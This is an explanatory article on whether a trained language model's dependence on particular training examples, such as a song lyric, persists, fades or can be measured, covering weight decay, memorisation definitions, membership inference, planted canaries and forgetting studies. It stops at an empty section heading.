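# Whether a trained model's dependence on particular data lasts, fades or can be measured

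## How training leaves traces of data in a model

Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples, such as news articles, songs, photographs or pages of code, contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. This is hard because each example shifts billions of numbers by tiny amounts, later examples shift the same numbers again, and the finished model contains only the numbers, with no record of which examples changed them.

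### One step of training

A language model is a function that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its output depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Small models today have a few billion weights and the largest have more than a trillion. $\theta$ stands for all the weights together.

The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a million gives 13.8, and certainty in the right token gives zero. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly. Moving every weight a little in the opposite direction to its gradient lowers the loss.

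Computing the gradient on the whole training set before every move would take far too long, so developers compute it on a batch, a small random portion of the data, make the move, and go on to the next batch. The simplest version of the step is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the average loss on batch $t$, taken at the weights $\theta_{t-1}$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move. Training repeats the step $T$ times, and $\theta_T$ is the finished model.

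Real training runs add weight decay, a slight shrinking of all the weights at every step, with a strength $\lambda$:

$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\, u_t .$$

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, write the update this way for AdamW, for years the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). Here $u_t$ is the gradient after AdamW has averaged it over recent steps and rescaled it separately for each weight. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, reports that since 2025 the leading open models with published recipes have used another optimiser, Muon, for most of their weights. Muon does the rescaling for a whole matrix of weights at once, but the equation has the same form. Weight decay was first used to reduce overfitting. Apte argues that in these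 models, which train on far more tokens than they have weights, its main use is now to keep training stable and lower the final loss.

The same paper illustrates the two forces with a toy model that has one weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{a}{2}(w-c)^2$. The data pull $w$ towards $c$ and decay pulls it towards zero, so it settles at $ac/(a+\lambda)$, a little short of $c$. Setting $a=0$ removes the data and leaves only the decay. Every step then multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the data's effect shrinks towards zero. In a real network, other data still affect the same weight and may hold it in place or move it elsewhere. A text's trace can therefore weaken both through shrinkage and through later updates that overwrite it.

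Three published training runs give a sense of scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) are the technical reports on large open models from DeepSeek and NVIDIA. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of smaller models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released its data and code along with the weights. The last column of the table shows what fraction of a batch a 300-token song lyric would take up.

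| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per batch | Steps ($T$) | Peak $\eta$ | Lyric's share of its batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 45 trillion | 100.6 million | about 447,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 part in 335,000 |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 25 trillion | 25.2 million | about 993,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 part in 84,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, by Ettinger and colleagues | 5.93 trillion | 4.2 million | about 1.41 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 part in 14,000 |

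The first two runs set $\lambda$ at 0.1. At DeepSeek's peak learning rate, decay therefore removes 26 millionths of each weight per step. With no gradient to oppose it, decay at that rate would halve the weights in about 27,000 steps.

A lyric's share of the tokens only roughly indicates its share of the step. Text that the model predicts badly tends to produce a larger gradient than text it predicts well, so an unusual lyric can affect the step more than its length suggests. Optimisers also carry a running average of gradients from step to step. The DeepSeek run used an averaging coefficient of 0.95, so the weight of a batch's gradient in that average falls by half after about 14 steps, and the gradient directly affects dozens of updates.

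The indirect effect is much harder to trace. Each gradient is computed at the weights left by the previous step, so removing one lyric from step 10,000 slightly changes every later gradient, including the gradients from other texts. Subtracting the lyric's saved gradient from the final weights $\theta_T$ would therefore not give the model that training without the lyric would have produced.

### From pretraining to a finished model

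Developers train language models in stages. The first, pretraining, uses nearly all the data, a broad mixture of web pages, papers, books and code. Bergsma and colleagues note that language models typically go through this data only once. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights, again using gradients, through shorter training on chosen material such as example answers to questions, pairs of better and worse replies, or problems with checkable solutions.

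Olmo 3 7B is a useful example because its developers published every stage of its training. The model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then on 50 billion tokens with many long documents, and then fine-tuned into separate versions for step-by-step reasoning and ordinary chat. The two middle stages together amount to about 2.5% of the pretraining tokens, but they come late. The learning rate also changes during training. In the DeepSeek run, it rises for 2,000 steps, stays at its peak until the model has processed 28 trillion tokens, and then falls to a tenth of the peak, so the same lyric would cause a smaller update to the model near the end than in the middle.

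Software shuffles the documents before pretraining, so when a given text appears is largely chance. A different shuffle gives different weights. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues ran the stage after pretraining twice, with the data in a different random order each time, and averaged the two sets of weights.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an earlier model from the same institute, came with more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps, and with tools that show which data the model trained on at each step. With these, a researcher can find the step at which a lyric appeared and compare the model shortly before and after it. But the record of when the lyric appeared is kept in files separate from the model, and it doesn't establish what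 effect the lyric had.

### Why the weights hold no list of sources

A small model doesn't have room to store all its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Other work using made-up facts found about 2 bits, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4.

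At 3.6 bits per weight, Olmo 3 7B can store roughly 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. That is about 0.004 bits per token of its pretraining data. The web pages in that data came from a pool of 9.7 billion documents, and giving each one a unique number would take about 33 bits per document. The model can store fewer than 3 bits per document, and that capacity also has to hold what it learns about grammar and arithmetic.

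DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest models, has 1.6 trillion weights, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens of training data. If the storage rate Morris and colleagues measured held at this size, the model could store about 0.17 bits per token. This is a long extrapolation, since they tested nothing above 1.5 billion weights. That capacity is far too small for the text, but the total would be more than enough for a list of ten billion document numbers. Training doesn't produce such a list because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token, and keeping track of where a phrase came from doesn't lower the loss unless it helps predict the text.

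These figures are averages, and a model need not spread its capacity evenly. Storing a 300-token lyric word for word takes a few thousand bits, a tiny fraction of 25 billion bits, so a model can store one song in full and almost nothing specific to a million others.

### A lyric seen once and a lyric seen hundreds of times

One such lyric might be on a single obscure web page and appear only once, early in pretraining. Another, famous lyric might appear 300 times. Shuffling would spread those appearances across the whole run, with about one every 4,700 steps in the case of Olmo 3 7B.

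Developers try to remove repeated text from their training data. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies, which cut their web documents by 66%, then near-copies, then any stretch of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly. A famous song would probably still get through many times, because a chorus quoted in a review, a forum thread and a fan's essay is short, and the pages around it differ. They also searched for repeated stretches separately in each of 56 portions of the data, so the search could not catch two copies that fell into different portions.

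*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment close to the lyric example. The researchers planted book passages, biographies and test questions in pretraining data, each between 0 and 256 times, and compared the resulting models with models trained without them. Memorisation grew with the number of copies. For the same number of copies, it was weaker in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. When all the copies fell in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorisation of them. These results suggest that a lyric seen once may not leave a lasting trace, although Wei and colleagues regard their tests as a lower bound on memorisation, so the tests could miss a fainter trace.

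The result about corpus size also makes the famous lyric seem less likely to have been memorised than its 300 copies might suggest. In 5.93 trillion tokens, 300 copies are about as dense as 5 copies in 100 billion. Two corpus sizes are too few to establish that only density matters, but if it did, the lyric would be near the bottom of the range that Wei and colleagues tested. However, their larger models memorised with fewer copies than their smaller ones did.

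### Three questions

Arguments about what a model owes to its training data often run together three things that need separate answers.

1. Does the dependence last? Later training may preserve the difference that a lyric made, or wipe it out.
2. Can anyone measure it? A dependence may be real and still too faint, or too expensive, to detect.
3. Can anyone assign it for one output? When the model writes a new song, this would mean giving each training text a share in that song.

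The simplest way to measure dependence is to train the model again without the lyric and compare the two versions. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-weight reasoning model at about $2.75 million, over 56 days, which rules out retraining as a routine check on individual songs. Anyone who could afford it would still have to separate the effect of one lyric from the differences that reshuffling the training data alone produces.

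Even if measurement shows that a famous lyric left a lasting mark on a model, a new song the model generates about rain may draw on that lyric along with thousands of others and much prose about weather. Their joint effect may not divide into separate shares. In *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Brando (2025) argues that training creates "persistent functional dependencies" on the data, but that there is no reliable way to trace a current model's output to the works behind it.

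The answers matter because payments and blame may come to depend on them. The European Parliament's press release *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector* reports that in March 2026 members voted by 460 to 71 for recommendations that include fair payment for creators whose work AI systems use. Paying a royalty for each output, or blaming particular training texts for a harmful one, assumes that the output can be divided among its sources.

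## What it can mean for a model to depend on a training example

A claim that a finished model still depends on a lyric can mean at least four things. It can mean that the weights would be different if the developer had left the lyric out, or that training on the lyric made the model better at predicting it. It can also mean that someone who examines the model can tell the lyric was in the training data, or that the model writes out the lyric when given its opening lines. Papers on memorisation and forgetting use all four meanings, and a model can depend on a lyric in one sense but not in another.

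### Four definitions

The weakest standard is a difference in the weights. Take a training run on a dataset $D$, and a second run with the same starting weights and the same order of data that leaves out one example $x$. The finished model depends on $x$ in this sense if

$$\theta_T(D) \neq \theta_T(D \setminus \{x\}) .$$

Any change the example makes to the model counts as dependence, even a change in the twelfth decimal place of a single weight that leaves the model's text exactly the same.

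Counterfactual memorisation is about prediction. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define it for a text $x$ that the model trained on at step $g$, as seen at a later checkpoint $c$:

$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty) .$$

$Y_c$ is a score for how well the checkpoint predicts $x$, normally the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole text. The first term is the score when the model trains on $x$ at step $g$. The second, marked $\infty$, is the score the same checkpoint would have had if the model had never trained on $x$. If training on a 300-token lyric raised the probability of every token from 0.20 to 0.22, $\tau$ would be $300 \times \ln(1.1)$, or about 29.

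A real training run gives only the first of these scores, so researchers have to estimate the second. Lesci and colleagues estimate it for averages over many texts, using comparable text that the developers kept out of training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained hundreds of models on random subsets of a dataset and compared the models that had seen a text with those that had not. This gives a score for a single text, but Lesci and colleagues point out that the score is an average over many training runs. It describes what models of that design tend to memorise, which may differ from what one particular model memorised.

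Membership inference is a statistical test of whether an example was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest such tests, the Likelihood Ratio Attack. The tester trains many reference models of the same design, about half with the example and half without it. The tester then measures each model's loss on the example and checks which group the target model's loss resembles. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models. The result depends on the tester as well as the model, since someone with less computing power or less knowledge of the training data would do worse.

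A text is extractably memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens, correctly produces the next $\ell$ tokens. This definition does not compare the model with one that never saw the text. Lesci and colleagues note the implicit assumption that such a model would fail, which is reasonable for a long and unusual passage but less so for a short or predictable one.

### Meeting one standard and failing another

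Training on text written from a template produces gradients that change a model's weights, but it leads to almost no counterfactual memorisation. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A document's score was the difference in token prediction accuracy between models that had trained on it and models that hadn't. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65, or 65 percentage points, while automated notices about new stock options scored below 0.04. The dataset contained many near-copies of these notices with different company names, so a model that hadn't trained on one notice learned its wording from the others.

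Garbled text also scored low, but that was because the models predicted it badly even after training on it. These models went through their data 60 times, so the high scores are a poor guide to ordinary single-pass pretraining. The low scores for templates should carry over better because they come from redundancy in the data.

The same reasoning applies to the famous lyric with 300 copies. Removing one copy leaves 299, so each copy may have a counterfactual memorisation close to zero even if the model can recite the song. A songwriter presumably cares about the song rather than one web page that quotes it, so the useful comparison is with a model trained without any of the copies.

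Finding every copy is hard. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that the models completed word for word from the first half. They deleted all exact copies of those passages from the data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Near-copies and shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and some passages were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches reduced this to about 1%.

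*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) nevertheless holds that successful extraction always implies membership. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Liu and colleagues call a completion extraction only if someone has confirmed that the passage was in the training data. Reproduction of a long and distinctive passage is strong evidence that the model trained on some form of it, but much weaker evidence that the model trained on any particular copy.

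A test can identify a text as training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce that text in any one attempt. Hayes and colleagues took a model with 140 million weights and picked the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be training texts. Of these, 713 were. The model would still have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the easiest of the 713 once.

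A membership test estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. For models with 10 million to 1 billion weights that trained on their data once, the test ranked a random training text above a random unseen one 55% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For many individual training texts, the test was correct about half the time, and reshuffling the data could change its answer. The models may still have predicted some of those texts slightly better because they had trained on them. In a simple enough model, the size of an effect that the test misses can be calculated exactly.

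### Averaging a stream of numbers

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, analyse gradient descent on about the simplest possible task, estimating the mean of random data. In one dimension the model is a single number $\theta$, and training shows it one random number $x_t$ at a time. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x_t)^2$, the gradient is $\theta - x_t$ and the step is

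$$\theta_t = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta\, x_t .$$

(Jagielski and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so in their version $1-2\eta$ replaces $1-\eta$.)

Suppose two copies of this model receive the same numbers in the same order, but one copy starts higher by $\delta$. Subtracting one update from the other cancels $x_t$ and leaves a gap of $(1-\eta)\delta$ after one step and $(1-\eta)^k\delta$ after $k$ steps. The gap never reaches zero, but with $\eta = 0.01$ it shrinks to $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, of its original size after 1,000 steps.

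But $\theta$ doesn't settle on one value either, because each new number moves it a little. If the numbers have standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\theta$ ends up scattered around the true mean with standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}} ,$$

which is about $0.07\sigma$ for $\eta = 0.01$. A gap of $0.00004\sigma$ is more than a thousand times smaller than that.

Suppose one reading, 100 standard deviations above the mean, enters the stream and raises $\theta$ by about $1\sigma$. An observer who later sees only $\theta$ has to guess whether the stream included that reading, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the other numbers follow a normal distribution, the accuracy of the best possible guess falls as follows.

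| Steps since the wild reading | Remaining shift, in units of $\sigma$ | Shift divided by scatter | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.69 | 64% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.09 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0006 | 50.01% |

Right after the wild reading, the observer is almost certain to detect it, yet $\theta$ is still 99 standard deviations away from the reading, so the model does not come close to reproducing it. After 1,000 steps, the observer does little better than chance. On average, though, $\theta$ is still very slightly closer to the reading, and its loss on the reading very slightly lower, than they would otherwise have been. Counterfactual memorisation therefore remains above zero even when this observer can no longer usefully detect the reading.

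An ordinary reading, one standard deviation from the mean, moves $\theta$ by only $0.01\sigma$. It is hard to detect even immediately afterwards, when the best guess is right about 53% of the time.

All of this assumes an observer who knows the distribution of the numbers but not the numbers themselves. Someone with the starting value and the full list, in order, can calculate $\theta$ with and without the wild reading and see which result matches, because a computer can easily distinguish two values that differ by $0.00004\sigma$.

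### What the observer doesn't know

Jagielski and colleagues prove a general version of the first half of this. They start two runs from the same point, take the first step on an example $v$ in one run and on its opposite, $-v$, in the other, and then continue both on fresh random draws from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. After $k$ more steps, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between the two sets of possible models is at most

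$$\frac{2\alpha}{k}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v .$$

Rényi divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. A small value limits how well any test can tell the two runs apart. The expression $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$ measures how unusual the example is compared with the rest of the data. In one dimension it is $(v/\sigma)^2$, so making $v$ ten times as large makes the bound a hundred times as large.

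The $1/k$ bound is very conservative because it must hold for every permitted learning rate, including tiny ones at which later data barely move the model. For a fixed learning rate, the exact expression in the proof falls exponentially. After 1,000 steps at the step size used in the table, it is about 27 million times smaller than the bound. Later data hide the example only if they vary in the direction of $v$, because otherwise no scatter builds up in that direction.

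A second theorem covers an observer who knows everything else. If two datasets differ in one row and the algorithm goes through them in the same fixed order, the two resulting means are never equal. Each step multiplies $\theta$ by the same factor and adds the same amount, so it can't turn two different values into one. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding on a real computer could in principle make the two runs meet.)

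Jagielski and colleagues also tried this attack on a classifier trained on small pictures of clothing in a fixed batch order. The attacker knew the whole dataset and the order, repeated the training with and without the target examples, and compared the results with the real model. According to the paper's text, the classifier was a logistic regression, and the attacker identified examples from the fifth pass through the data with 97% accuracy even after 95 passes. The text attributes the 3% error rate to small, unpredictable variations in the arithmetic of graphics processors. The figure's caption instead describes a neural network and perfect accuracy after 45 passes of further updates. On either account, the examples left a trace that lasted a long time, but an attacker without the training records steadily lost the ability to find it.

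A developer who kept the data, the order and the random seeds is better placed to answer a question about dependence than an outsider, who usually lacks that information. The main obstacles to making the same comparison on a large language model are the cost of retraining and the difficulty of making thousands of processors repeat a calculation exactly.

Developers can also add randomness on purpose. Differential privacy is a guarantee that limits how much any single record can change the probabilities of an algorithm's possible results, and a common way to get it is to add random noise to every training step. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved that under certain conditions this protects early records more than late ones. If training uses $n$ records, one per step, the bound on the Rényi divergence for the $t$-th record is

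$$\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon}{n+1-t}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{2L^2}{s^2} ,$$

where $L$ is the largest possible gradient and $s$ is the scale of the noise. With 1,000 records, the bound for the first is a thousandth of the bound for the last, and the bound for record 501 is one five-hundredth.

The proof requires the loss to be convex, roughly meaning shaped like a single bowl, and reasonably smooth. A gradient step of moderate size then never moves two models further apart, and the noise added at each step hides part of the gap between them. The order of the records can be public, but the intermediate models have to stay secret, because only one step's noise would protect a record from anyone who saw the model just after that record's step. Releasing checkpoints from such a run would undo the extra protection for early records.

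The formula gives an upper limit on leakage, so the actual leakage may be lower. It also relies on noise that developers of ordinary language models don't add, so it doesn't show that those models forget. The result of Jagielski and colleagues, in which the randomness comes from the data, is the closer analogy for those models.

### Effects that never fade

The averaging example and Feldman and colleagues' theorem both rely on a bowl-shaped loss, which has a single lowest region for training to return to. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and a small push at the right moment can decide which one the model ends up in.

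Jagielski and colleagues constructed an example of this with k-means, a standard method for sorting points into $k$ groups. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. They set $k = 2$ for data with three clusters on a line, at $-1$, $0.03$ and $1$, so the algorithm had to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. The first batch of data held ten points from each outer cluster and, in some trials, one extra point at $-0.01$.

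Without the extra point, the centres lie near $-1$ and $1$, and the boundary between the groups is near 0. When points from the middle cluster arrive later, most fall just to the right of the boundary and join the right-hand group. The extra point usually joins the left-hand group and moves its centre to about $-0.91$, which shifts the boundary to about $0.045$. Most of the middle cluster then falls to the left of the boundary and joins the left-hand group instead. Once the middle cluster has joined a group, it pulls that group's centre closer, which makes the merger harder to reverse.

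Adding 100 new points from each cluster didn't undo the choice. From the final groups alone, an observer could tell whether the extra point had been there in 97% of 200 trials, and never reported it when it was absent. This result depends on a delicate set-up, in which the middle cluster sits almost on the boundary and the first batch has only about 20 points. With thousands of points in that batch, one more would hardly move the boundary. The example proves that permanent effects are possible but doesn't suggest that they are common. Jagielski and colleagues found that the image, speech and language models they tested did forget.

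*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) uses an even more artificial example to show that no guarantee of extra protection for early records can cover every loss function. The theorem of Feldman and colleagues and its later extension to repeated passes over the data both apply only to restricted kinds of loss. Annamalai constructed a non-convex loss function that encodes information about every intermediate model into the next one, so the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate ones together. Nobody would train a useful model this way. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) reports a milder result for non-convex losses. When batches are small relative to the noise, hiding the intermediate models may reduce leakage, but the leakage levels off above zero however long training continues.

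Experiments on real networks suggest that early changes to the weights can grow as training continues. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on identical data in the same order. Very early in training, altering a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. They checked this by averaging the two sets of weights in varying proportions. If the averaged networks have a clearly higher loss than either copy, the copies are in separate regions of low loss. The same alteration had no such effect later in training. Pretrained networks were far more stable, although additional pretraining made some language models less so.

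Kwok and colleagues altered weights directly rather than removing training examples, but one of their methods imitates a single extra training step. It therefore seems likely that leaving out one lyric early in training could noticeably change the final weights. But this wouldn't help anyone trace the difference back to the lyric, because almost any other small change at the same moment could also have changed the final weights. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that existing tests can't use such effects on the course of training, and that better tests might show early examples fading more slowly.

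Whether an example's effect persists therefore depends on the definition. For a lyric that appeared once, early in pretraining, the difference in the weights very probably lasts to the end and may even have grown. Any improvement in predicting the lyric may have become tiny. An outsider probably can't detect that training used it, though a developer with complete records might be able to, and the model most likely could never recite it. Jagielski and colleagues define forgetting relative to a test. In their definition, a model has forgotten an example if, $k$ steps after last training on it, a given attack succeeds no more often than a given rate. A stronger attack could therefore show that a model still remembers an example it was counted as having forgotten, even though the model hasn't changed.

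## How quickly single examples fade during training

### Planted canaries

To see how fast an example fades, researchers have to measure its trace repeatedly during training. Jagielski and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in that one was also trained on a small set of planted examples. They then continued training both models without those examples and checked at intervals whether they could still use an attack to identify which model had been trained on them.

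The researchers planted examples in two ways. In the Poison procedure, the planted examples are in the training set from the start, and the researchers remove them at a chosen step. This imitates pretraining a model on sensitive data and then fine-tuning it on other data. In the Inject procedure, the model trains on ordinary data except for one update on the planted examples at a chosen step. This is closer to a single pass over a huge dataset, where a text's position in the order can matter a great deal.

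For speech and language models, the planted examples were canaries drawn at random from a large set $S$ of possible canaries in the same format. The researchers ranked all of $S$ by the model's loss and calculated each planted canary's exposure:

$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |S| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s) .$$

A canary the model never trained on typically falls halfway down the ranking, which gives it an exposure of 1. Each extra unit of exposure halves the number of candidates an attacker would have to try before reaching the canary. Before ranking, the researchers subtracted the average loss of reference models trained without the canaries from the model's own loss, so that a canary didn't score well merely because it was easy to predict.

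Researchers planted canaries 20 times each in LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech, and removed them after 50,000 training steps. Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the next 10,000 steps, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never trained on. A language model with 110 million weights forgot faster, but it had also memorized less. One injected batch of random-token canaries, with up to 100 copies of each, raised its exposure only to about 2, and exposure fell back to 1 within 10,000 steps.

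The researchers used membership inference on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reported its precision, the share of flagged images that were in the training data. Guessing would give 50%. With ten copies of each planted image in a single batch, precision stayed very high for several passes through the data and took ten passes, or about 50,000 steps, to fall to roughly 65%. In a related test, precision for images planted ten times took about 20,000 steps to drop below 70%, and even then these images were easier to detect than images planted once had been after 200 steps. Images that were hard for a fully trained model also faded more slowly than easy ones.

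These rates depend on the canaries as well as the models. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted secrets in fine-tuning data and found that a model could copy a secret from its input yet fail to recall it when the input no longer contained it, even after extensive repetition. Recall could become reliable when training required the model to predict the secret from the surrounding text. Changing when a canary appeared, or which other canaries accompanied it, also substantially changed the measured memorisation, even with the same number of copies. The fall from 14.0 to 5.6 is therefore good evidence that those canaries faded, but a poor basis for predicting how long a model would remember a song lyric.

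### Why unusual images can be forgotten both often and slowly

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding about difficult images. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted what they called forgetting events, in which a classifier labels a training image correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. They checked each image only when it came up in a batch, because checking every image after every update would have taken too much computation. Their counts are therefore lower bounds.

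Over five training runs, the classifiers never forgot 91.7% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a more varied set of small photographs, the figure was 31.3%. The images they forgot most often looked unusual or ambiguous. When the researchers gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, those images were among the most often forgotten, and every one was forgotten at least once.

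The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A model keeps labelling a clear photograph of a plane correctly largely because it learns the same thing from many other photographs. Toneva and colleagues could remove a large share of the least forgotten images and still train a competitive classifier, so a model's success on such an image is weak evidence that it depends on that image. With a mislabelled photograph, training on other images pushes the model towards the true label, so its answer keeps flipping. But nothing would lead a model that never trained on the photograph to favour the wrong label, so a membership test may be able to detect even a slight remaining preference for that label.

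### Separating memory from general improvement

Lesci and colleagues developed a way to measure fading for ordinary text in an existing model, without planting examples or training new models. Fading is hard to measure because a language model gets better at predicting nearly all text as training continues. A later checkpoint may therefore predict an old batch better than an earlier checkpoint did, even though the batch's contribution has shrunk.

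Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics. It compares how much the score on a batch has changed since just before the model trained on it with how much the score on held-out text has changed over the same period. For a batch seen at step $g$ and a checkpoint $c$, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big) ,$$

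where $\bar Y$ is the average log-probability of a sequence and $\infty$ marks the held-out text. The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| | Just before training on the batch | Just after | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the batch | −5,000 | −4,930 | −4,690 |
| Average score on held-out text | −5,100 | −5,090 | −4,810 |
| Change in the batch's score | | +70 | +310 |
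| Change in the held-out score | | +10 | +290 |
| Estimated memorisation | | 60 | 20 |

At the last checkpoint, the model predicts the batch better than at any earlier checkpoint, but memorisation has fallen by two thirds. The batch's score is then 120 higher than the held-out score, but 100 of that difference existed before the model trained on the batch.

The method assumes that, without training on the batch, the model's scores on the batch and on the held-out text would have changed by the same amount on average. This can hold even if one is harder than the other, as long as the difference is constant. It would fail if, for example, later training data resembled the batch more closely than it resembled the held-out text. The method also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is hard to dispute.

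Lesci and colleagues applied this to the models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for such research and released in *Pythia*. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated all the batches between two checkpoints as one group and sampled 100 sequences from each. They therefore first measure a typical sequence about 500 steps after the model trained on it, when some forgetting has probably already happened.

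The smallest model showed memorisation immediately after training on a text, but none that lasted. In larger models memorisation was stronger and lasted longer, and on average it stopped falling about 25,000 steps after the model had seen the text. At the end of the first pass through the data, after 95,000 steps, many of the earlier groups of examples no longer had a statistically significant effect. The most recent groups had the strongest effects, which the researchers attribute to the falling learning rate. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that results from a model with 410 million weights predicted those from the 12-billion-weight model well.

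The plateau is less certain than the initial decline, partly because the two are averaged over different selections of text. An average taken 80,000 steps after exposure can include only text from the start of training, while one taken 5,000 steps after exposure includes text from almost the whole run. With 100 sequences per group, a small effect could also fail to reach statistical significance.

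### A test that found no effect of order

Biderman and colleagues had concluded that order has little effect on memorisation in the same family of models, and that developers can't protect a text by placing it early. They gave the 12-billion-weight model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence, checked whether it reproduced the next 32, and counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512. The counts closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when events occur independently at a constant rate. Lesci and colleagues do recommend placing such texts early, and suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistics.

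Biderman and colleagues may have found no effect of training order partly because of how they tested for one. They compared the number of memorised sequences per batch with a constant-rate model, using a plot that sorts the counts by size and so discards the order of the batches. A modest trend would be hard to see in such a plot. If the rate rose steadily from nine memorised sequences per batch to eleven, the variance of the counts would be only about 3% higher than under a constant rate.

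The difference between the measures probably matters more. Raising each token's probability by a few per cent changes the average score but rarely changes which token is most likely, and a sequence passes the extraction test only if the model gets all 32 tokens right. The sequences that pass may depend little on any one exposure.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) divides the sequences that a finished Pythia model could complete into those with more than five copies in the training data and those with five or fewer. It compares them with sequences that had similar numbers of copies but that the model could not complete. After about 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model was already predicting the rare memorised sequences better than the comparison group. With at most five copies at random positions,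 the chance that the model had trained on any given one of these sequences by then was only a few per cent, so most of the early gap must have another source. The sequences may have been easier to predict from the start, or the data may have contained near-copies that the count missed. In either case, the result is some evidence that the position of one copy makes little difference to whether the finished model can complete a rare sequence.

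Eichin and colleagues also examined how other training data affected the memorised sequences. At each saved checkpoint, they simulated an update on other text and compared its direction with the direction that would improve the model's prediction of the sequence. For frequently repeated sequences, updates on other data slightly opposed that improvement from about step 256 onwards. For rare sequences, the two directions were close to perpendicular, so other data did little harm on average. The researchers conclude that frequently repeated text needs its repetitions to stay memorised, while memorised rare text is largely unaffected by other updates. However, they selected only rare sequences that the finished model could still complete, which excluded any that other updates had erased. The result therefore doesn't show that rare text usually resists forgetting.

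### Changing when the copies appear

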